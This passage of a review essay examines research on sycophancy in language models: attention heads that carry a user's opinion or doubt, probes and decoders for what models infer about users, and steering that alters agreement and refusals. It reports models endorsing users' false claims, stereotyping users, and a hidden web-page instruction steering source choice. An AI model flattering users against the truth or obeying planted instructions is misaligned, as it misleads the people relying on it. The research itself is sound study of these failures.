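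(−0.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.25

The patch has undone a quarter of the opinion's effect, but the model still answers B. With these numbers, it would switch back to D once the value passed one third, where Δ_patched is zero.

### A late shift in preference

In an influential early study, *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each preceded by a user's opinion naming a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so not all of it is factual sycophancy.

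They then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer they rescaled the logits of the four answer letters so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The model had no clear preference in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in the plain run, while the user's option pulled ahead in the run with the opinion. In that second run, the correct answer never gained a strong lead. So the opinion seems to have stopped the model from settling on the right answer in the first place.

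Wang and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the lens's probabilities differed between the two runs. The difference stayed negligible through the middle layers and rose sharply only near the end. They concluded that sycophancy emerges in two stages, first as a shift in the preferred output and then as a deeper divergence in the model's representations.

The two stages may be a single process. Rescaling the logits hides their size. For instance, logits of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first option the maximum score of 1, although its probability is only 27%. KL divergence stays close to zero until the probabilities move apart. A single preference that grew steadily stronger would therefore show up first in the rescaled scores and later in the KL divergence.

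Wang and colleagues' patching experiment gives the account only limited support, because they patched at layer 32, the last one, where they were more or less copying a finished answer. Copying the plain run's activation into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%, but these results tell us little about how the opinion produced the answer.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar transition with medical questions and hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The hinted answer took over at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. They also trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct answer, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's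 answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

I would expect the same numbers without any erasure.

Without a hint, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained on those runs may only detect the upcoming answer. It would then fail in this way whenever the model was about to say something else. One of Joswin and colleagues' examples also counts against erasure. Given the hint, Gemma reasoned correctly through a case of untreated diabetes, then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning.

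### Separating the opinion from the answer

Any head that helps produce the answer letter will behave differently when the model outputs B instead of D. Comparing the plain run with the opinion run therefore finds both the heads that carry the user's opinion and those that would help produce any answer. Chen and colleagues separate the two with a third run, in which nobody states an opinion but the correct letter changes.

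| Run | User's opinion | Helium | Hydrogen | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | B | D |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B | B |
| Label-swapped | None | B | D | B |

The model's answer changes from D to B in both of the lower rows. B is correct in the label-swapped run, because it is now the label for helium. A head that retrieves answers should matter in both comparisons with the plain run, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the opinion run.

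Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from science, medicine and engineering. They kept those that the model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the labels or texts of the options, to exclude questions where it had only memorized a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of these questions. The rest of the analysis uses only the questions whose answers changed, each with its most effective wrong opinion, so the sycophancy rate starts at 100%.

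The logit lens gives all four answer letters a probability near 25% up to layer 16, after which they separate. Patching from the plain run into the label-swapped run has almost no effect before layer 17, where the normalized logit difference jumps. Chen and colleagues call this step *answer retrieval*. But patching into the opinion run starts to have an effect around layer 12, so something about the user's opinion has reached the last position several layers before the logit lens shows any answer. They call this earlier step *opinion registration*.

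The order is the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where retrieval starts just after layers 17 and 27, respectively. For Llama and Gemma, these are the layers where Joswin and colleagues saw the hinted answer take over. The logit lens probably showed the model retrieving an answer that the opinion had already biased, rather than the start of sycophancy.

### Heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onward, largely the same heads mattered in the opinion run and the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of effects. These heads are called *answer-retrieval heads*. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some, called *opinion heads*, had a large effect only in the opinion run.

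Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. In the opinion run, the opinion heads strongly encode the option the user named and only weakly encode the correct one. The retrieval heads encode the answer the model is about to give, which is the correct one in the plain run and the user's in the opinion run.

Patching four opinion heads in Llama cut sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in the other models, where patching ten heads cut sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

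A developer couldn't use this patch in a real conversation, since it requires a matching run without the opinion. Setting a head's output to zero is more practical but also removes anything else the head does. In Llama, zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. The largest gains from zeroing a single head were 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. But every user in this test was wrong. If the heads carry opinions regardless of whether they are true, zeroing them should also stop the model from learning from a user who is right.

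### A pointer to the user's option

The opinion heads might only copy the letter B. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with three other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original format.

| How the user states the opinion | Correlation with original format | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a free-form trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
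| Rejects the model's first answer and names another option | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes an option without using any of its words | 0.86 | 8 |

In the last format, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars." This description contains neither the option's letter nor any of its content words, so the heads can't be copying either one. They also differ from *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. None of the top ten opinion heads met both standard criteria for induction heads.

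The heads could still carry the answer itself in some early form, or a pointer such as "the option the user prefers," which later heads look up in the prompt. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. The output should still promote the original answer if it carries that answer, but should be mostly useless if it carries a pointer, because the new prompt doesn't contain the option it points to.

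Moving a retrieval head's output from the first question to the second made the first question's wrong answer substantially more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about one fifth of that effect. So the opinion heads seem to carry mainly a pointer, perhaps with a little of the answer's content.

A pointer would also explain a result from Joswin and colleagues. For each question, they computed the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding that difference to the run without a hint switched between 63% and 82% of the answers to the hinted letter, depending on the model. Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7%, no better than a random vector. If the signal identifies a particular option in a particular prompt, averaging over questions with different hinted options would largely cancel it.

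### Doubt that names no alternative

In the exchange with GPT-4 about rice, the user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The user named no preferred answer for a head to attend to. Chen and colleagues compared this wording with a version in which the user rejected the answer and named another. The correlation between the early heads' effects in the two versions was 0.27, and only four of the top ten heads were the same.

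Some of the heads that mattered under bare doubt had the opposite effect when the user named an answer. After the user objected, probes could still decode the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads, but replacing the heads' outputs with those from before the objection made the model more likely to give that answer again. Chen and colleagues infer that these *pushback heads* carry the original answer in order to suppress it, so that another option can win. The inference is reasonable, though measuring directly how the heads' outputs change each letter's logit would make it firmer.

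The evidence comes from Llama and Mistral. When the user expressed doubt without naming another answer, Llama changed 38.6% of its answers and Mistral changed 10.7%. Gemma changed only 0.8%, which left 12 questions, too few to analyze. Genadi and colleagues had already found, in smaller models, that the heads most predictive of such reversals attend to the user's expression of doubt. If this division between opinion and doubt holds in other models, disabling the opinion heads would leave much of the sycophancy caused by doubt in place, and a test in which the user always names an answer would not detect it.

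### Persuasion and good evidence

The retrieval heads serve purposes unrelated to sycophancy. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) had a user argue for a wrong answer before listing the options. They tested Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Chen and colleagues' model. Replacing the output of one head in layer 17 with its output from the run without the argument raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the next best head.

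Restoring only the head's attention pattern, which determines how much information it takes from each earlier token, recovered 42.1 points. The head therefore appears to copy whichever option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by redirecting its attention.

Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe different ways of redirecting a head's attention. A head sets its attention by comparing a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* computed at each earlier position. Sun and colleagues found that earlier heads respond to keywords in the user's argument and alter the representations of the answer options' tokens, which changes the keys. Chen and colleagues found the opinion in the residual stream at the last position, where it would presumably change the query.

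Both routes probably exist. Chen and colleagues patched only the last position, so they couldn't have detected changes to the option tokens. Sun and colleagues traced the route through the option tokens, but they also found that restoring each of three heads in layers 14 and 15 of Llama raised the probability of the correct answer by 6 to 9 points. Those heads may carry the argument straight to the last position. The order of the prompt also matters, because tokens can only take in information from earlier tokens. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the user's argument came before the options, so the option tokens could take it in. In one of Chen and colleagues' variants, the opinion came after the options, which rules out the route through the option tokens, and early heads still carried the opinion to the last position.

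Sun and colleagues then tested a case where the model should change its answer. They began with questions that the model correctly said it couldn't answer, and added a passage that answered them. Copying the layer-17 head's output from the run with the passage into the run without it produced the newly supported answer in 44.6% of cases, and no other head in Llama had a larger average effect. This head was also the most important when an instruction hidden in a web page made the model choose that page as its source. Disabling it to prevent sycophancy would probably make the model worse at using good evidence.

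### Heads shared with lying

Researchers find a different set of heads when they compare false opinions with true ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses prompts in which the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" It ranks heads by how much their average output differs between wrong and right answers, then ranks them again using true and false statements that no user has endorsed, a contrast it calls factual lying. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads.

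Setting those 13 heads to zero raised Gemma's agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The paper concludes that models detect the user's error but still agree.

Zeroing an opinion head makes a model less sycophantic, but zeroing these heads made Gemma more so. They therefore can't carry the user's opinion to the answer, and seem instead to help the model resist a false one. Chen and colleagues object that the method was bound to find such heads. Both sets of prompts contain an opinion and differ only in whether it is correct, so the comparison probably picks out heads that track truthfulness. The paper's own control is consistent with this objection. The overlap in Gemma stayed at 13 of 15 when the lying task was replaced with another task that required judging correctness, and fell to 5 when the task no longer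 required it.

The results also vary between models. When the ranking used patching instead of differences in output, 10 of the top 15 heads overlapped in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but raised it in Gemma. Qwen's accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% both before and after zeroing. That is no better than guessing, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that the model's knowledge survived.

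Qwen gives some support to the claim in the title. Gemma presumably didn't agree with the user on most of the wrong-opinion prompts, so an error signal averaged over them is weak evidence about the cases where it did. But Qwen agreed with every false belief in the test, and 25 of its top 34 heads still overlapped. Some of its heads evidently respond differently to true and false opinions even though it endorses both. It is less clear whether this amounts to knowing that the user is wrong, because Qwen judged the isolated statements poorly.

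### Registering an opinion without seeking approval

The opinion heads are good causal evidence that a model represents what the user thinks the answer is, and that this changes which option it retrieves. They don't show that the model wants approval, because a pointer to option B doesn't indicate whether the user would be pleased to hear B.

The early heads carry a claim even when it isn't presented as the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues found this by replacing "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" in the variant that placed the claim after the options. The result also held in the base model, before any post-training. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that removing weights that support sycophancy weakens the effect of corrections from reliable sources.

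In tests by Wang and colleagues, all seven models agreed more with an opinion introduced by "I believe" than with the same opinion attributed to someone else, by 13.6% on average. The user's claimed expertise made little difference. The gap could reflect a tendency to please the user, or the models may have learned to treat the user's own statements as more relevant to the conversation than reports about third parties.

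A better test would keep the stated answer fixed and vary what the user hopes to hear. One user could write, "I think it's B, and I'd love to be right," and another, "I think it's B, but I'm hoping you'll prove me wrong." A pointer to the user's answer would pick out B in both prompts. If the model agreed with the second user less often, researchers could patch activations between the two runs to look for the heads responsible. Those heads would be much better candidates for an approval-seeking computation than the opinion heads.

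## Reading out what the model has inferred about the user

Two users can propose the same answer but hope for different responses to it. To treat them differently, a model has to represent something about them beyond that answer. Researchers use the term *user model* for whatever a model represents about a user's identity, beliefs, preferences or intentions. Most studies that looked for a user model started with identity, which is the easiest part to label.

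### Probing for identity

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat-13B for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Later work followed their approach.

1. Obtain conversations with known user attributes. Real conversations rarely come with such labels, so GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote 13,900 artificial ones. A typical instruction asked for a conversation with a male user and added that it should reflect the user's gender. When GPT-4 guessed the attribute from the conversation alone, it matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could rarely judge education unless the user stated it.

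2. Choose a token position. For the *reading probes*, the researchers appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and saved the residual stream at its final token. For the *control probes*, they appended nothing and used the last token of the user's message.

3. Train the probe. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression for each category, such as "older adult" against all other ages. They used 80% of the conversations for training and the rest for testing.

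4. Change the inferred attribute and compare the answers. They added a probe's weight vector to the residual stream in layers 20 to 29 while the model replied. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 tried to tell which answer belonged to which setting.

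The reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate and the control probes 91% to 96%. When the control probes' vectors were used for steering, GPT-4 matched the model's answers to the settings for 93% to 100% of questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the reading probes' vectors. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the changes to the answers would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights without steering, but claimed there were no direct flights when steered toward a low socioeconomic status.

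The token position affects what a probe can show. A reading probe reads the model's activations just before the model would name the attribute, so it may detect a conclusion that the model reached only because the added sentence prompted it. A control probe reads them just before the model answers the user's actual question, when a user model would have to be present to shape the answer. This may also be why the control probes steered better, although they were slightly less accurate.

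The steering results are causal evidence that these directions can change what kind of user the model writes for. But a vector that only promoted words associated with wealth could also produce answers that GPT-4 would match to a wealthy user.

### A classifier that sees only the words

In a talk, Fernanda Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the dashboard study, raised a related worry about the probes. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe might be detecting what the model has inferred about the user, or only the mention of a Rolls-Royce in the text.

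Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much about the user could be predicted from the words alone. Garg trained a classifier on the same artificial conversations, using the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model involved.

| Attribute | Guessing | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
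| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the word classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below it. The reading probe's largest lead is on gender, where it makes roughly 29 errors in 480 test conversations and the classifier makes roughly 38. The classifier does about as well when given only the user's messages (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the imaginary users wrote.

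Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which Garg takes as a sign that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. That explanation seems right for age and socioeconomic status. But for gender, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached an accuracy of only 0.77, so those conversations probably just contain fewer clues to the user's gender.

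Probe accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which Yida Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would also rise with depth if the model were only gathering words and not inferring an attribute, because a probe reads a single position at the end of the prompt, and attention heads need some layers to bring the words that reveal an attribute there.

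None of this refutes the existence of a user model. A model can only infer who the user is from the conversation, so where the wording gives the attribute away, both a word classifier and a probe of a real user model will succeed. Garg describes the room left between them as *headroom*, and measures how much of it a probe recovers:

share of headroom = (probe − words only) / (ceiling − words only)

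The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input, assumed here to be 1. For gender, this gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 with unrounded scores. For education, the result is negative. Garg does not rely much on these figures because, with only 2 to 8 points of headroom, a tiny difference in accuracy changes them a lot. On these conversations, probes could score nearly the same on a model that represents the user perfectly as on one that does not represent the user at all.

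To decide between them, researchers would need conversations whose wording either doesn't reveal the attribute or reveals it through cues absent from the probe's training data. The second approach has worked for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Garg trained a word classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, where it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The published truth probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, so wording can't explain their success. For user attributes, a researcher could train a probe on conversations in which users mention their jobs and test it on conversations in which users mention their homes.

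Another option is to keep the words that suggest a trait, such as wealth, but change whether the trait belongs to the user. For example, a user who owns a Rolls-Royce and a user who washes Rolls-Royces for a living both mention the same car. If the examples are varied enough that no other word predicts the trait, only a model that tracks the user should be able to tell the two apart.

### Stereotypes against stated identity

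In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used new cues in this way. They built 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B from templates, so they knew what each user had revealed. Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information. Six rounds followed about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them neutral and others stereotypically associated with a group.

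They trained their probes on the introductions alone, which are easy to classify, and the probes reached 100% accuracy. The informative test came later in conversations where the user had stated no identity but talked about things like miso soup. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

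A word classifier trained on the introductions would have had little evidence to use, since they don't mention miso soup. So the models do connect stereotyped interests with a stated identity, which the earlier probe accuracies could not establish. It is less clear that the models attribute the identity to the user. In the templates, users talk about their own tastes, and the same probe might also detect the identity if a user asked what to cook for a guest who loves miso soup. The probes also became unreliable outside their training data. In neutral conversations, the Llama and Gemma probes drifted toward classifying users as children.

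The models' answers suggest that the connection sometimes matters. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, but indirect requests revealed more. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop.

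Stereotypes could outweigh what users had said about themselves. When users stated one gender and then discussed topics associated with another, Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For some groups, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56.4% to 74.2% of predictions) than the stated one (23.9% to 39.3%). Gemma was also the only model whose answers to indirect questions consistently followed the gender stereotype, which it mentioned in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers.

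Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the model. Steering toward the stated identity made it the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. Steering toward "no information" did not work, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

This evidence is causal, but what the direction represents is somewhat ambiguous. The researchers trained the probes at the end of "I think the race of this user is", where the next word would name the group, so the probes' weights may partly promote that word. At high steering strengths, the answers contained only the group's name. Similarly, the "no information" direction could reflect an uninformative greeting more than the model not having judged the user.

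### The user's beliefs and the model's own

A model that agrees with a user in order to please them must also represent the user's belief separately from what it represents as true. If it stored only one answer and overwrote it with the user's, it would agree because it had been misled rather than to please the user.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) looked for this separation in stories. In a typical story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and the barista either sees the swap or misses it. Linear probes on the models' attention heads could read both whether a claim about the pitcher was true and whether the barista believed it. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about the character's beliefs, which is evidence that the models use this information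 when they answer.

Simple word counts are less likely to explain a probe's accuracy here than they are for user attributes. The barista believes "it's oat milk" if she missed the swap and "it's almond milk" if she saw it. Whether she believes a claim therefore depends on the combination of the claim and what she saw, which no weighted sum of separate word counts can capture. A linear probe that gets all four cases right must be using a combination that the model has already computed.

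Later work found that such representations improve with model size and fine-tuning, but also shift with the wording of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs, using stories in which two characters each change an object and may not see what the other does. They found that the model marks characters, objects and states by their order in the story. When asked what a character believes, it uses those markers to look up the right state in the earlier text. The markers resemble the pointer to a user's preferred option that opinion heads carry. Because the model looks up the state when asked, it may not store a summary of anyone's beliefs in advance that a probe could find.

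In these studies, the model's "own" belief means whatever the story establishes as true, and the other beliefs belong to fictional characters. For real users, the opinion heads are still the closest causal evidence.

### Asking a decoder about the user

Sycophancy probably depends less on a user's age than on whether they seem anxious, suspicious or eager for reassurance. An ordinary probe can detect these traits only if someone has listed and labeled them in advance. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) removes this limit by fine-tuning a second language model, the *decoder*, to answer questions in ordinary language about the first model's activations. The decoder is trained on activations paired with questions and answers about them.

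Researchers at Transluce applied this approach to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. They created datasets for identifying such inferences and trained decoders to extract them. The decoders did better than asking the model directly and also worked in new contexts.

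Neither result rules out that the decoder does some of the inferring itself. A decoder is a language model that has learned the same stereotypes, so if the activations show only that a user talked about clothing design, it can still infer that the user is a woman. A decoder can also easily outperform direct questioning, because models tend not to say what they have assumed. A fair comparison would give a similar language model the text of the conversation and ask it what the first model has probably inferred about the user.

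Choi and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which their decoder predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internals, including edits to particular circuits. These edits don't change the conversation, so a decoder that relied only on cues in the text couldn't predict their effects. This links the decoder's readout to information that affects the model's behavior, not just information that can be decoded.

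In a follow-up from Transluce, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train two networks to predict a model's behavior from its activations. The first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the second uses the list to answer questions about the model. The researchers report that this method can reveal attributes of the user that the model has inferred but not stated. People can inspect the list, but even when a concept helps predict behavior, an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses it.

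### Neurons behind an inference about gender

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that contribute to a model's guess about the user. In their examples, a user mentions a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the gender field, so the model's next word had to be its guess.

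They then gave each MLP neuron an *attribution score*, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the predicted word. It is the neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output score changes with that activation, computed by treating the model as linear around the current input. For each gender, they used AUROC to find the neurons whose attribution scores best separated users of that gender from the others.

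| Gender | A high-scoring neuron | AUROC | Share of output score, this gender / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Layer 24 | 1.000 | 5.2% / 1.0% |
| Female | Layer 25 | 0.902 | 5.0% / 2.3% |
| Non-binary | Layer 18 | 0.999 | 10.0% / 1.8% |

An attribution score is closer to causal evidence than a probe's accuracy is, because it approximates a neuron's effect on the output. Arora and colleagues showed that their method can find neurons that affect the output by testing it on questions about state capitals, where adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. But they report no test in which they changed the gender neurons and checked whether the infobox changed, so the effect of those neurons is still unconfirmed.

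Another reason for caution is that the model had to write a gender, so some of the neurons may only help produce words like "Male" and would do the same for a fictional character. The researchers excluded seven of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users from other circuits because those neurons are active on every input. The model's inference also was not at a fixed token position, which made it hard to access and is a problem for any probe that reads only one position.

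### Inferred intent and refusal

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding a representation of the user that researchers can both read and rewrite. The model's behavior depends on what it has inferred about the user, even if the inference is wrong, so the method takes its labels from the model's own answers to questions about the user and doesn't require researchers to label users. It uses two frozen copies of the same model.

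1. The researchers show the model a conversation *c* and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?" They average its answers over several wordings and option orders. The result, *b*(*c*), is a probability for each possible value of an attribute.

2. They run the first copy on the conversation alone, take its activation *h* at the last token, and compress it into a *user vector* of 128 numbers, 32 times fewer than in *h*:

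   *v* = *Ah*

3. They give the second copy a question about the user but no conversation, and add the user vector to its activation *h*′ at the same layer:

   *h*′ ← *h*′ + *Bv*

4. They adjust only the matrices *A* and *B*, to make the second copy's answers *b̂*(*c*) match the model's answers in step 1. The quantity to minimize is the average KL divergence between the two, KL(*b* ‖ *b̂*).

The second copy doesn't receive the conversation, so its only information about that user comes from *v*. Holmov and colleagues trained the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B with about 50,000 conversations, a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts. The study covered 13 user attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI, emotional state and intent.

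To test whether they could change the model's representation of the user, the researchers took the difference between the average user vectors for two values, such as "male" and "female", and added it through *B*. They then counted how often the model's answer about the user changed to the new value.

| Answers changed by steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
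| Ordinary activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Random vector | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The user vector clearly works better than ordinary difference-in-means steering, but it is not very selective. In Llama, the same interventions changed 37% of answers about attributes they were not meant to affect.

Probes read out information about the user almost as well from the compressed vector as from the full activations. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.66 to 0.68 on the compressed vector and 0.70 to 0.72 on the full activations. Holmov and colleagues compared these probes with random vectors but not with a text classifier, so the scores alone leave the same doubt as those in the dashboard study.

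They trained other probes on prompts that opened with an explicit declaration, such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on other prompts of that kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained their probes on declarations, so those probes may be much less accurate on real chats than on templates.

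The most important experiment concerned the user's intent. Four of the attributes, including intent, shared almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A benign user was also represented as trusting, tolerant of errors and conversational, so this is more like a general good-user direction than a specific representation of intent. In Llama, a user vector's position along this direction predicted whether the model would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.94 over 390 prompts. This result shows only that the inference about intent can be read out of the model. People who ask for harmful things look adversarial, so the inference would predict refusals even if the model didn't use it.

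Holmov and colleagues therefore held the requests fixed and changed the intent Llama inferred. They used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and pushed the model's activations from "adversarial" toward "benign".

| Intervention | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Intent: adversarial to benign | 62% |
| Gender: female to male | 87% |
| Random directions | 87% |

Any push of that size lowered refusals by about 11 percentage points, and the intent vector lowered them by a further 25. This is good causal evidence that the direction affects behavior. The result also supports the method because training adjusted the matrices only to reproduce answers about the user, not to change refusals.

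It is less clear whether the direction represents the user or the request. The training data included about 31,000 adversarial prompts, many of which presumably asked for something harmful. The difference between the average benign and adversarial user would therefore also include the difference between a harmless and a harmful request. Adding the direction could make the model treat the request as harmless without changing how it represents the user. The comparisons with random directions and the gender vector don't control for this.

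A better control would remove the part of the intent vector that lies along a direction for harmful requests and test whether the vector still affects refusals. Researchers could also build the vector from users who ask for the same thing for different reasons, such as a locksmith and a burglar asking how to pick a lock. If that vector still changed refusals, there would be much stronger evidence that the model represents the user's intentions.

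The three models' user vectors are also arranged in similar ways. After rotation and rescaling, a user vector from one model changed another model's answer to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Some similarity is expected because all three models were given the same conversations and the same questions about them. The average vector over all conversations corresponds to a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical and benign, though confidence was high only for "benign".

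One of the 13 attributes is whether the user seeks the truth, seeks confirmation or wants to persuade. A computation aimed at winning the user's approval would need something like this attribute, and the models' answers about it can be read and changed like their answers about the other attributes. But Holmov and colleagues' behavioral test covered only refusals in one model. They did not check whether a model agrees with more false claims when it represents the user as seeking confirmation.

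## Testing whether inferences about the user drive sycophancy

When a user asks "Did I mess up?", a chatbot has to infer whether they want honesty or validation. It may validate users too much because it infers, often wrongly, that they want validation. If so, changing that inference should change how much it validates them.

### Asking models what they assume

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B state their assumptions about the user before replying. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models hold beliefs. In the open-ended version, the model described the three most likely kinds of user and gave each a probability. For example, one user kept parking in reserved spaces at supermarkets, including one for pregnant women, and asked whether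 this was wrong. GPT-4o gave a 30% probability that the user knew they might be in the wrong but wanted reassurance.

"Seeking validation" was the most common word pair in the models' descriptions for three of the datasets: requests for personal advice, messages about conflicts between people, and Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses on these datasets. On ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common pair was "creative writing".

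In the structured version, the model scored nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues expected six to increase sycophancy, including the assumptions that the user wants emotional support, wants validation, is right, or knows more about the situation than the model. They expected the other three, that the user wants objectivity, information or practical help, to reduce it. They then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on the three ELEPHANT criteria of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

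The more strongly a model assumed that a user wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The assumption that the user was right correlated with accepting the user's framing at 0.47. But a distressed message could produce both a high score for emotional support and a sympathetic reply without the score affecting the reply. The judge also counts phrases like "I am sorry to hear this" as validation, though they are often appropriate.

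Asking for the assumptions sometimes made the replies more sycophantic. So a stated assumption can affect the reply that follows it, but this doesn't establish that the same assumption affects the reply when nobody asks for it.

### Steering with the assumptions

To look for the assumptions inside the models, Cheng and colleagues averaged Llama's activations over all the tokens of each prompt and trained linear probes on these averages, each to predict the score for one assumption. They tested nine assumptions in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, using scores from several models, which gave 63 probes. The probes distinguished high scores from low ones with average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 on the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 on the smaller one.

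Many of these probes use one model's activations to predict another model's stated assumption. For example, a probe might predict the score Gemini gave a prompt from Llama's activations by detecting sad or uncertain language, even if Llama had inferred nothing about the user. A classifier given only the text, like the one Garg used for demographic probes, would help measure how much of a probe's accuracy the wording explains.

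Another check partly addresses this problem. The researchers added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" to the end of a prompt, and repeated this for the other assumptions. All but two of the probes gave significantly higher scores to the positive version. The rest of the prompt was identical, so the topic and the user's tone can't explain the difference, though the instruction explicitly states the assumption the probe is meant to detect.

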